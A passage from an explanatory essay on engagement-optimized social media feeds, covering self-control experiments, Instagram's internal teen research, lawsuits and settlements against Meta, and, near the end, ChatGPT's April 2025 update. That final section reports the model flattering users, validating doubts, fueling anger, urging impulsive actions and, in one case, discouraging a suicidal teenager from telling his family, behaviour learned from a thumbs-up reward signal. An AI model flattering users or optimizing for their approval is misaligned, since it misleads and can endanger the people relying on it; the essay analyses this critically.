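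The company in this model wants to make its users happy, but it does harm because it mistakes what they do for what they want. The model therefore supports the view that feeds do harm by optimizing for a bad target more than the view that profit is to blame.

### Teaching the algorithm

Users might be able to fix the problem themselves by refusing the posts they regret until the recommender stops showing them. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) analyzes when this is worth the effort, using a model in which the reflective self decides whether to accept a recommendation and the impulsive self decides how long to stay with it.

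In one of Shirali's examples, a person wants calm music while working but also loves a certain singer, whose songs are distracting and keep the person listening longer. The algorithm maximizes listening time and plays the singer by default because enough other people want the singer. The listener reveals a preference for calm music by refusing those songs, but gives up the pleasure of hearing them.

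Refusing the singer is worthwhile only if the listener looks more than r(b) / (r(b) − r(a)) recommendations ahead, where r(b) is the value of calm music and r(a) the value of the singer. If calm music is worth 10, that threshold is 5 recommendations when the singer is worth 8 and 20 when the singer is worth 9.5. A less patient listener accepts the singer every time and, in Shirali's words, is "aligned to the algorithm's objective."

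A "not interested" button that takes a little effort to click makes teaching easier, because the listener can send a clear signal without refusing every song. Suppose the singer holds the listener's attention twice as long as calm music and the effort of clicking is set at 0.5. The number of recommendations in the first case then drops from 5 to 3.25. If the singer holds attention ten times as long, the number drops only to 4.85, so the button helps least against the content that holds attention longest.

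Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm can work out how users behave, but tests neither assumption on real people. Still, the model shows why "users can train their feeds" is a weak defense of engagement ranking. Training a feed takes foresight, and people get into trouble with feeds because they lack it.

### Paying people to cut down

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) measured how much of people's use comes from self-control problems. It defines addiction as a combination of habit formation, where using something today increases the desire for it tomorrow, and self-control problems, where people use more than they would have chosen in advance. Kleinberg and colleagues' model includes only self-control problems.

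In 2020 the economists recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads and had them install an Android app that recorded their screen time. The study counted time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, so its results include ordinary browsing, though they are usually described as being about social media.

Randomly chosen participants received $2.50 for each hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. They used the apps 56 minutes (39%) less per day than the comparison group. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less for the next three weeks and 12 minutes a day less for the three weeks after that. This lasting reduction is evidence of habit formation, since people with no habit would have returned to their old level of use immediately.

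The researchers had told these participants about the payments three weeks in advance. Someone who wanted to earn as much as possible would have started cutting down early, to weaken the habit before the paid weeks. Participants cut down early at most 12% as much as the researchers' model predicted for people who plan ahead. Yet they correctly predicted that their use would stay lower after the payments ended. People seem to know that their habits build up but don't act on that knowledge.

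People also open the app out of habit, contrary to the assumption in Kleinberg and colleagues' model that opening it is always a considered decision. More than 70% of the participants said they often or always checked their phones as soon as they woke up.

Separately, the researchers gave a random group a tool for setting daily time limits on each app, without paying them to use it. A new limit took effect the next day, and most people could not override it immediately. The tool cut their use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks, and 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept those limits through the final weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 for three more weeks with the tool. When choosing between the bonus scheme and a fixed payment, 24% said they valued the bonus more because they wanted a reason to cut down.

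The demand for limits shows that people expect to overuse the apps later, so the market distortion here is an internality. People without limits also repeatedly underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, even after the survey had reminded them of their recent use.

The study's best-known estimate is that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This is a modeled long-run effect, whereas the 16% reduction from the limits is closer to a direct measurement. The model starts from the 22 minutes that the limits saved and adds the effect of habit, because each day's overuse increases the next day's. The researchers assumed that the limits removed all self-control problems, which makes the estimate conservative, but it also depends on assumptions about how quickly habits fade and how demand responds to price. Most of the other assumptions they tried gave larger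 estimates.

### Whether to call it addiction

*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief for the Brookings Institution's Hamilton Project, gives more detail on how much people differed. Lack of self-control added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones.

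Psychiatrists use "addiction" more narrowly than economists do. Their main diagnostic manual in the United States, the DSM-5, recognizes gambling disorder as a behavioral addiction but has no such diagnosis for social media, and researchers still dispute how to define one. In the experiment's opening survey, 84% of participants often or always had at least one experience that the researchers classed as a sign of moderate addiction, such as using the phone longer than intended, and 41% had at least one sign of severe addiction. A definition that covers 84% of a sample is too broad to identify who needs treatment. The economists' definition is useful because it is measurable, but the study's finding that 31% of use comes from self-control problems does not mean that 31% of users are addicts.

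The participants were also volunteers for a study of phone use, and people who wanted help cutting down had more reason to join. Reweighting the sample to resemble the adult population in traits such as age and income raised the estimate, but it can't correct for a desire to cut down. The surveys also walked participants through setting limits to match the screen time they considered ideal, and the researchers expect that simply offering the tool would have had a smaller effect. However, they have good evidence against the idea that people set limits only to please them. Participants kept their limits for 12 weeks, and those who used the limits most also showed more desire to cut down on other measures.

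Hoong (2021), which the economists call an important antecedent, found signs of substantial self-control problems in a smaller experiment that encouraged people to use similar tools. Participants in the 2020 experiment were 34 years old on average, and results for those under 30 were similar. The experiment took place early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when people spent more time on screens, but participants' feelings about their phone use had changed little since 2019.

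The companies' own tools are weaker than the one in the experiment. Allcott and colleagues note that most large platforms and phones have time limits, but few people use them, partly because they are buried in settings menus. Apple's and Google's versions let people override a limit immediately. Some flexibility is reasonable, since people may abandon a tool that locks them out when they need an app. The researchers therefore also tested versions that let people extend a limit after waiting 2, 5 or 20 minutes, on the theory that temptation often passes quickly. A company that had caused overuse by mistake could offer a short wait like this and prompt everyone to consider it. If the result resembled the experiment's, use might fall by about 16%, which gives the company a strong reason not to offer it. The experiment can't show whether that is why the tools stay in the menus.

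### Mood after people leave

Cutting use that people regret should make them feel better, and it does, slightly. In the 2020 experiment, the bonus raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. The limits raised it by 0.04, which was not statistically significant. Most of the gain came from better concentration and less distraction, and neither treatment had a significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety.

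Other researchers have paid people to leave a platform altogether. Before the deactivation study that Meta ran with academics around the 2020 election, seven experiments had kept people off social media for at least a week. The largest, by a team that included Allcott and Gentzkow, had people leave Facebook for four weeks and found an improvement of 0.09 standard deviations in well-being. The election study had a sample about 20 times as large and found smaller gains, 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. It measured well-being with only three questions about mood.

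A gain of 0.060 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 52nd percentile. Allcott and colleagues compare it with the average psychological intervention in a review of many studies, which improved mood by 0.27 standard deviations, so leaving Facebook for five extra weeks did about a fifth as much good. They also note that a different index of young people's emotional state fell by 0.37 standard deviations between 2008 and 2022. Nothing in these results suggests that adults' use of one app could account for a decline that large.

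The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) objected to a post on X that emphasized both gains, because the Instagram result is not statistically significant after correction. The Facebook result is still significant, and experiments with different samples and different ways of getting people to cut down also keep finding small improvements, so the effect is probably real, though small.

People who left Facebook spent most of the freed time on other phone apps, and people who left Instagram spent all of it on them. The study may therefore understate the benefit of giving up all ranked feeds at once.

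The volunteers had agreed to leave the app for $25 a week, so people who would have demanded more did not take part. The study's weights correct for differences in age or education but can't correct for this difference in willingness to leave. This could bias the results in either direction, since people who are easily persuaded to leave may be the ones the app harms most or the ones who hardly care about it. The timing before a stressful election could also have affected the results, although people who followed politics closely did not benefit more from leaving than others.

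Surveys dominate this debate. A 2022 review of research on social media and well-being included 226 correlational studies. Experiments remain much better evidence. When Allcott and colleagues applied the standard survey methods to their own data, the results differed from the experimental ones in directions they could not predict.

### Students who would pay for everyone to leave

People can be stuck with an app even if they have perfect self-control. Bursztyn and colleagues measured how many American college students were in that position with TikTok and Instagram. In the summer of 2023, they asked students to put a price on a four-week break from the app under three conditions.

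| Who leaves | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| The student alone | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| The student, after the researchers have asked all participating students at the university to leave | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| Every participating student, by one person's decision | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

To get students to name their true prices, the researchers told them that a computer would draw an offer at random, and that anyone selected whose price was below the offer would get the full offer. Naming an inflated price couldn't increase the payment, but it could make a student miss an offer worth accepting.

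60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on the app's presence at their university, even though both apps look valuable by the usual measure, the price in the top row. The median TikTok user valued the app's presence at minus $10, and the median Instagram user valued it at $10. Students who didn't use the apps would pay even more to have the users leave, though the study had only 25 people who didn't use Instagram. When the researchers asked a separate group about map apps, students on average wanted to keep them.

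Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report in *Product market traps in social media* that, among students who stay on an app they wish would disappear, fear of missing out was the main reason for 40% of the TikTok users and 76% of the Instagram users. They call this situation a product market trap. Each person who joins makes life a little worse for those who stay out, an externality that builds until staying out is worse than joining. A time limit wouldn't free anyone from this trap, since each student already makes the best choice available given what everyone else does.

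The trap also weakens a reassuring comparison in economists' work on self-control. Allcott and colleagues put the loss from overuse at about $20 billion a year in the United States, and compare it with estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its users. But such estimates usually correspond to the price in the top row, which Bursztyn and colleagues show can be high even when users would prefer the app to disappear.

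The weak point of the trap study is that the campus-wide break never happened. The researchers had promised to carry it out if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university, but they didn't reach that share at any university. They concede that this "may come close to the boundary of deception." Instagram participants on average thought the break had a 45% chance of happening, and those who thought it more likely valued the app less, so disbelief probably didn't create the result.

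In addition, only 57% of the students who used TikTok and 46% of those who used Instagram agreed to join the deactivation study, which required them to share their account names. Those who refused seem to like Instagram more, since 39% of them would prefer a world without it, compared with 57% of those who joined. That 39% is still a large share, but the average prices in the table probably make the apps look worse than prices from all students would.

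Only 33% of TikTok users in the study said they would prefer to live in a world without it, while 60% would rather have everyone at their university leave for four weeks. A student might enjoy a month's break that everyone takes together and still want the app back afterwards. The prices are therefore better evidence about a break than about abolishing TikTok.

The middle row of the table suggests that getting many people to leave may not be enough. Even after the researchers had asked everyone else to leave, the average student still wanted nearly $40 to follow. *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difficulty in Australia, which barred children under 16 from the major platforms in December 2025. Four months later, about 25% of the 14- and 15-year-olds surveyed were complying. Teenagers said two out of three of their peers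 would have to comply before they did, and two months later compliance had fallen to about 5%. These results fit a trap in which nobody wants to leave alone, but a ban that is easy to evade would also fail among teenagers who simply like the apps.

A company may not know that its product is hurting users through an internality. A trap, however, gives the company a reason to make staying away more unpleasant, because doing so gains it users. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of Apple's messaging app, which marks people without iPhones as outsiders by showing their messages in green bubbles. Their experiment doesn't test whether TikTok or Instagram deliberately did anything similar.

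### Whole apps and ranked feeds

All of these experiments changed whether or how much people used an app, but not how it ranked posts. Someone who leaves Instagram gives up the ranked feed along with friends' photos, notifications and the pressure to post. Any of these could cause the regret.

Some evidence suggests that ranking isn't necessary for the harm. A study by Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, cited by Allcott and colleagues, found that Facebook worsened college students' mental health as it spread from campus to campus in 2004 and 2005, before it had a news feed. Fear of missing out doesn't require a ranking algorithm either, since a chronological Instagram feed can still show students a party they missed.

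The chronological-feed experiment on Facebook showed that ranking increases use, but not whether people wanted to spend the extra time. Allcott and colleagues draw a distinction that would settle this. Engaging and addictive features both increase time spent, but an engaging feature makes people want to allow themselves more of an app in the future, while an addictive one makes them want to restrict it.

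Researchers could test whether the extra time spent on ranked feeds is compulsive or mostly enjoyable by randomly assigning people a ranked or a chronological feed and then offering everyone the time-limit tool. If the extra time is compulsive, people with the ranked feed should set stricter limits relative to their use and pay more for the tool than people with the chronological feed. The 2020 experiment came close, but its limits applied to whole apps, so participants couldn't limit suggested videos without also limiting friends' photos.

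## Instagram, teenagers and the Los Angeles verdict

The experiments on compulsive use recruited adults and college students, but much of the public argument about social media concerns younger teenagers. That argument intensified in September 2021, when The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported that Instagram's own researchers had found the app harmful to many teenage girls. One slide from 2019 read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." A presentation from March 2020 gave the figure as 32%.

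### One in three of whom

The 2019 headline left out a condition. According to Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, a copy of the slides that the company released with its own comments, researchers asked Instagram users in six countries, aged 13 to over 65, whether they had gone through particular hard experiences in the past 30 days, such as loneliness or unhappiness with their bodies. Each person answered six such questions, chosen at random, and the experiences could have happened on Instagram or off it. People who answered yes to any of them then got follow-up questions about one of those experiences.

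One follow-up question asked whether Instagram had no impact on the problem or made it a lot better, a little better, a little worse or a lot worse. Only girls who had felt bad about their bodies that month saw the question about body image. If 40% of girls had felt bad, for example, one in three of them would be about 13% of all girls.

Fewer than 150 teenage girls answered the body image questions, so the "one in three" figure represents fewer than 50 girls across six countries. Even a random sample of 150 would have a margin of error of 7 or 8 points, and this sample wasn't random.

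Pratiti Raychoudhury, then the company's head of research, published more of the results in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (2021). It gave these answers from teenage girls who said they had each problem. The "worse" shares for body image and suicidal thoughts are 100% minus the other two columns.

| Problem | Instagram made it better | No impact | Instagram made it worse |
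|---|---|---|---|
| Body image | 22% | 45.5% | 32.5% |
| Sadness | 57% | 34% | 9% |
| Loneliness | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| Anxiety | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | 38% | 49% | 13% |

On 11 of the 12 problems, more girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. The exception was body image, which the Journal had based its story on. Among boys, more said it helped than hurt on all 12.

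Raychoudhury was right that the Journal's account was lopsided. But in its comments on the slides, the company repeatedly insisted that a survey of perceptions can't support causal claims, while Raychoudhury wrote that the same slide "shows that Instagram helps many teens." If the survey can't show that Instagram harms girls who dislike their bodies, it also can't show that the app comforts girls who are sad. A lonely girl who messages a friend, for example, may credit the app for comfort that came from the friend.

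The deck also covered "problematic use," the complaint at the center of the later lawsuits. Among users of all ages who reported it, about 30% said Instagram made it worse, and roughly as many said it made it better.

### Forty teenagers and sixteen answers

Other press quotations came from a second deck, from October 2019, which combined focus groups with an online survey in the United States and Britain. Fitton, Read and Thompson (2022), in *Understanding Instagram’s Deep Dive into Teen Mental Health*, reviewed its 66 slides and counted 1,221 American and 1,282 British respondents. Meta gives slightly higher numbers, about 2,600 in all. The focus groups involved 40 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in London and Los Angeles.

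One slide reported that teenagers blamed Instagram "unprompted" for rising anxiety and depression. The researchers had recruited the 40 teenagers because they had problems such as low self-esteem or worries about their bodies. The discussion guide also told interviewers to ask, "How might social media make someone's mental health worse?" A teenager might still have blamed Instagram before hearing that question, but the groups can't show how common that view is.

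The most alarming finding was that 13% of British and 6% of American teenagers who had thought of suicide traced the desire to Instagram. The survey asked teenagers to tick any feelings they'd had in the past month from a list that included "Feeling like you wanted to kill yourself," and then asked whether any of those feelings had started on Instagram. According to Facebook, the percentages on the slide left out teenagers who said none of their feelings had started on the app, which alone roughly doubled the figures. Only 16 respondents said that suicidal thoughts had started there.

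Some other percentages were also too high. The survey asked teenagers how bad it felt to be under pressure to look a certain way on Instagram. They could answer that they hadn't experienced this, but the analysts dropped those answers. Suppose 40 of 100 teenagers hadn't experienced it, 40 felt bad and 20 didn't mind. The slide would show that 67% felt bad, though only 40% did.

Meta's corrections sometimes overstated the case for Instagram. Raychoudhury wrote that teenagers were "roughly 3 times" more likely to say that Instagram made them feel better about their lives than worse. The American figures were 346 for better and 137 for worse, a ratio of about 2.5.

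Teenagers who were dissatisfied with their lives were more likely to say that Instagram made them feel worse. They were also more likely to say this about other parts of their lives, so unhappiness may have affected all their answers. But about a third of the teenagers wanted Instagram to help them control the time they spent on it, which matches the experiments on adults' self-control.

The slides are therefore poor evidence of how many girls Instagram hurt. A media researcher who posted them all in *The Facebook Files on Instagram Harms* concluded that they were no "smoking gun." They are better evidence about the company, because they show that by 2019 its staff were telling colleagues, in the first person plural, that Instagram made some girls feel worse about their bodies. Companies normally want their researchers to look for such problems, and Meta says it used the findings to add well-being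 guides and controls on sensitive content.

### Project Mercury

A survey like Instagram's can't show cause and effect, but Meta had also run an experiment. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), a Reuters report, describes it, citing a court filing by American school districts that are suing the platforms. In 2020, in a study code-named Project Mercury, Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to measure the effects of quitting Facebook. After a week away, people reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and said they compared themselves with others less.

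Meta called off further work and didn't publish the result. Internally, it said the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the findings. One employee disagreed, writing that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison." According to Fast Company, the plaintiffs say Meta then "lied to Congress about what it knew."

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, replied that Project Mercury was a pilot. LegalReader quotes him as saying that researchers designed the study to overcome "expectation effects" and that it ended because it failed to do so. Someone who has read for years that Facebook makes people miserable will expect to feel better without it, and may report feeling better for that reason alone. Researchers can't control for this with a placebo, as they would in a drug trial, because people know whether they have given up Facebook.

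This is a real problem, but it affects every experiment in which people knowingly leave a platform. The academics who ran the 2020 election study with Meta found a small improvement in mood among people who left Facebook, and they published it despite the same weakness. Project Mercury's result was therefore unsurprising, and publishing it would have added little to what researchers already knew.

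The timing also complicates the plaintiffs' story. The year Meta stopped Project Mercury, it paid for a much larger study of what happens when people leave its apps, and gave the outside academics the final say over what they published. A company determined to avoid the answer wouldn't have done that. But Meta kept the study it controlled private. The school districts' lawyers chose which internal messages to quote, so the filing, like the documents leaked in 2021, probably shows Meta at its worst.

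### Suing over features

A 20-year-old woman, known in court as KGM or Kaley, brought the first of these lawsuits to reach a jury. She said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had made her mental health worse. She sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap, the company behind Snapchat. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial.

Kaley's lawyers first had to deal with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law under which a website isn't liable for what its users post. If she had sued because Instagram showed her videos about extreme dieting, Meta could have answered that other people made the videos. Her lawyers sued over the product's design instead. They pointed to infinite scroll, which means a feed has no last page; autoplay, which starts the next video unless the viewer stops it; notifications; and algorithmic recommendations. They argued that such features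 lead to longer and less intentional use, whatever the posts are about.

Autoplay removes a moment at which the user might have decided to stop, much as tempting posts do in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

Judge Carolyn B. Kuhl accepted that the claims concerned design and let the case go to trial. Over five weeks, lawyers for both companies repeatedly objected that the evidence was straying into content. YouTube also argued that it isn't a social media platform. On March 25, 2026, the jury found that each company's negligence was a substantial factor in causing Kaley's harm. It awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. The $6 million total equals about 16 minutes of Meta's 2025 revenue.

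In June, Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed a notice of appeal on July 7 (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), and YouTube followed on July 13 (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). The appeals court had not ruled by early December.

### Whether design can be separated from content

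Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), by Mike Masnick, attacks the legal theory behind the verdict, though Masnick calls Meta "a terrible company." He asks readers to imagine Instagram with the same scrolling, autoplay, notifications and recommendations, but showing only videos of paint drying. He argues that nobody would become addicted to it, so the features do harm only through the content they deliver, and a lawsuit over the features is really a lawsuit over content. He quotes the law professor Eric Goldman, who calls the line between design choices and publishing decisions "illusory."

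Masnick is concerned about free speech. Every site that carries users' posts has to put them in some order, and he notes that even "newest first" is a design choice. If plaintiffs can sue over any such choice, Section 230 protects very little. A volunteer who runs a forum about model trains can't afford to defend those choices in court the way Meta can.

The thought experiment shows that the features do nothing on their own, but they may still add to the effect of content people want to watch. Researchers could test this by keeping the videos the same and turning autoplay on for some viewers and off for others. If the viewers with autoplay watched longer and regretted it more, autoplay would be part of the cause, even though it would have no effect without the videos.

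Masnick's argument is stronger for recommendations than for autoplay. One can describe autoplay without mentioning any video, but a recommender chooses which posts a person sees, so holding a company liable for those choices comes close to holding it liable for the posts. Recommendations are the feature that matters most to the argument about engagement-optimizing feeds, and they are also the hardest to challenge in a lawsuit over design.

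### What the jury decided

To win a negligence case, a plaintiff has to show that the defendant didn't take reasonable care and that this was a substantial factor in causing the harm. A substantial factor need not be the only or main cause. Jurors in a civil case only have to find the claim more likely true than not, and in California nine of the twelve are enough. California sets a higher standard for punitive damages, which require clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, so these jurors evidently thought the companies had done something worse than make a mistake.

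The verdict supports the claim that the companies' choices departed from their users' interests. Twelve jurors with no stake in the case heard five weeks of evidence from both sides, which is more scrutiny than any leaked memo has received.

The verdict is much weaker evidence on whether feeds harm teenagers in general. No one can observe how Kaley would have grown up without Instagram and YouTube, so the jurors had to judge from testimony about one life. The finding also doesn't separate the effects of recommendations from those of notifications or endless scrolling. And the jury didn't have to decide whether she would have been better off with a chronological feed, the comparison in most of the experiments.

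The verdict is also compatible with studies that find tiny average effects. Suppose Instagram made one teenage girl in 100 seriously ill, worsening her mental health by one standard deviation, and did not affect the other 99. The average would fall by 0.01 standard deviations, too little for any of the experiments on leaving Facebook or Instagram to detect. The girl who became ill would still deserve to win her lawsuit, but her win would be almost no evidence about how Instagram affected the other 99.

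### The dispute over teenagers' mental health

After the verdict, Meta said that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app." A few months later, in a separate case brought by the state of New Mexico, Judge Bryan Biedscheid found nearly the opposite, writing that Meta's platforms were a "significant contributing factor" in a mental health crisis among the state's young people. His finding concerns a whole population, and researchers have been arguing over whether such effects exist at that level.

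Fitton and colleagues list studies that link social media to poor sleep, depressive symptoms and negative body image, and others that find it gives teenagers useful support and contact with friends. These correlations can't settle whether social media harms teenagers, because those who are already unhappy may turn to their phones.

Critics of the platforms also point out that teenagers' mental health worsened as social media spread. Meta answers with more recent federal survey data. The share of Americans aged 12 to 17 who had a major depressive episode in the past year fell from 20.8% in 2021 to 15.4% in 2024, and the share with serious suicidal thoughts fell from nearly 13% to 10%. Meta says social media use held steady or rose over the same period.

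A drop of about a quarter is hard to reconcile with the view that time spent on social media is the main cause of teenage depression. But 2021 was a pandemic year, and some of the drop may be recovery from the pandemic. Depression might also have fallen further if teenagers had used these apps less. Neither this drop nor the earlier rise is good evidence of whether the platforms cause depression.

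Experiments would give better evidence, but few have involved anyone under 18. The nearest evidence is from the 2020 election study, in which leaving Instagram improved mood most among women aged 18 to 24. Their gain was about 30% as large as the decline in young people's emotional state between 2008 and 2022, though the two were measured differently. A gain of that size would matter if it held for millions of girls, but it comes from one subgroup in one study, and when a subgroup is picked out for having the largest effect, the estimate tends to be too high.

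Experiments on individuals also miss effects that pass between people, which may be the main way the apps hurt teenagers. A girl who deletes Instagram still goes to school with classmates who compare themselves with what they see on it. The study that found harm as Facebook spread from campus to campus captured such effects, since whole colleges got access at once, but those students were older and Facebook was then a very different product.

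Australia's ban on accounts for children under 16 might have been a modern version of the campus study, but so few teenagers obey it that any change in mood would come mostly from teenagers who still use the apps.

As of late 2026, there is reasonably good evidence that social media harms some teenagers, but not that it explains most of the decline in their mental health. Judge Biedscheid's phrase, "significant contributing factor," may turn out to be right, but the research doesn't yet justify much confidence in it.

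### Other cases and their remedies

The New Mexico case began when state officials investigating Meta created a profile for a fictional 13-year-old girl, which the state said was soon flooded with sexual content and solicitations. On March 24, 2026, the day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law. Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids* describes the verdict as a finding that Meta hid the full scope of the mental health harm its apps caused. That finding is about what Meta told the public, whereas Kaley's case was about how Meta and YouTube built their products.

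In August, Biedscheid added $567 million for a fund to treat and prevent the harm. ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reports that he likened the platforms to factories. Factories are also economists' standard example of an externality.

The state had also wanted changes to Meta's recommendation systems. According to The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026), the judge ordered better tools for detecting children under 13 but declined to make Meta change its algorithms, because such an order might conflict with Section 230 and the First Amendment. Meta said it would appeal.

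A second New Mexico case is easy to confuse with the first, but it produced a much larger sum and didn't concern teenagers' mental health. In October, a different judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading Facebook users about privacy, misinformation and hate speech (Hendricks, 2026, *No corporation is too powerful*).

The biggest settlement came in August, a week into a federal trial in Oakland, California. Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states, according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026). The states had accused it of designing features to addict children and hiding the danger. Meta also agreed to impose a hard cap on children's daily use, require pauses, stop push notifications during weekday school hours and limit features such as "like" counts.

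The daily cap resembles the time limits that adults set for themselves in the 2020 phone experiment. Meta had offered weaker tools for years and had already introduced restricted accounts for teenagers, but it accepted a hard cap only during a jury trial, when Mark Zuckerberg was due to testify. This suggests that the cap takes away something Meta would rather keep. Meta's acceptance doesn't show that the cap will make children happier, since Meta would also have accepted a useless measure to end the trial.

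A second Los Angeles trial would have tested whether another jury agreed with the first. Two teenagers, Kadence and Shawna, had sued over the same kinds of features. TikTok and YouTube settled with them in the weeks before the trial, Meta settled during jury selection, and Snap settled on November 2, the week opening statements were due. In *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026), child safety campaigner Sarah Gardner says Snap feared what its internal documents would reveal. She may be right, but a company that thinks it did nothing wrong also has reason to settle after two juries rule against Meta in two days. Because the terms are confidential, the public can't use the documents or the settlement amount to determine Snap's motive.

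So far, the cases have made engagement-seeking design more expensive but haven't changed the formula that ranks the feed. Under the settlement, a 15-year-old in Virginia should get no Instagram notifications during math class and reach a hard stop after a set time each day. The terms Ortutay lists would also screen out bullying and harmful posts about eating disorders, but they don't require Meta to stop ranking the remaining posts by predicted engagement.

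## AI assistants trained on user approval

Feeds are a useful precedent only if newer AI products share the conditions that made feeds harmful. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT is the obvious product to check, because more than a billion people use it each week and OpenAI has trained it partly on their approval. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of the mistake.

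### The April 2025 update

A chatbot writes its own answers instead of choosing among other people's posts. It uses a language model, which is software that has learned from large amounts of text to predict which words come next. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company turns such a model into an assistant. OpenAI first trains the model on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them, and training makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. The score combines several "reward signals," such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it.

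The April update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI also trained the model on fresher data and changed how it used its memory of earlier chats.

The weight on each signal matters here as much as the points did in Facebook's 2018 formula. One user mockingly asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea had potential. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a frank answer scores 0.8 on the older signals and 0.4 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.2, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.88 to 0.78. If the weight is 0.5, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.05 to 1.00. A signal that does no harm at a low weight can therefore change which answer the model learns to give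 when its weight is raised.

OpenAI's explanation was similar. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check." (Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear.) The company also saw cases in which memory made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence that memory did so in general. In a shorter post a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed the problem on focusing too much on short-term feedback. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

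Thumbs-up ratings are stated preferences, closer to the survey answers that critics want feeds to use than to clicks or watch time. Training on them still went wrong, because people usually rate an answer before they find out whether the advice was good. Someone who is told that their business plan is brilliant may click thumbs-up and then lose their savings on the business a year later.

### What the tests missed

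The new model generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and the company's safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, discouraged it. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of real users and compares their behavior with everyone else's, and those users liked the new model. Only some of the experts who chat with each model before release noticed a problem, saying that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users liked it, and later called that decision wrong.

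Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They found that the version that won the A/B test, known internally as HH, had also made users more likely to come back every day, a detail OpenAI had left out. By then, the team that runs ChatGPT treated the rate of return as an important measure. The staff responsible for the chatbot's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

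OpenAI reversed the update within days, whereas Facebook took three years to correct its weights for the angry reaction. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had decided that the model's behavior was unacceptable, and that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

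But the earlier version had the same fault. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and these included the March version that OpenAI had just restored. The March version had brought gains in math, science and coding that the company did not want to lose. GPT-4o remained the default model until August, when GPT-5 replaced it.

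OpenAI's release of HH looks mostly like a mistake about a proxy. The company had said publicly that it didn't want flattery, and it reversed the update as soon as vocal users complained. But when it kept the March version, it knew about the fault and accepted it in exchange for a more capable product. That decision resembles Facebook's choice of the weaker "bad for the world" demotion, except that OpenAI gave up some safety to keep the model's skills, which users want.

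Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT that year. Nine of them went to the hospital and three died. One was Adam Raine, a California teenager who began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March and killed himself in April. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis hotline, but it also discouraged him from telling his family. OpenAI has denied that its product was responsible for his death.

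These cases can't show how often a flattering chatbot causes a crisis, since some of these people might have had one anyway. OpenAI later estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15%, or about 1.2 million, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. To judge whether ChatGPT contributes to psychosis, researchers would also need the rate among similar people who don't use it.

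### Training models to win customers and votes

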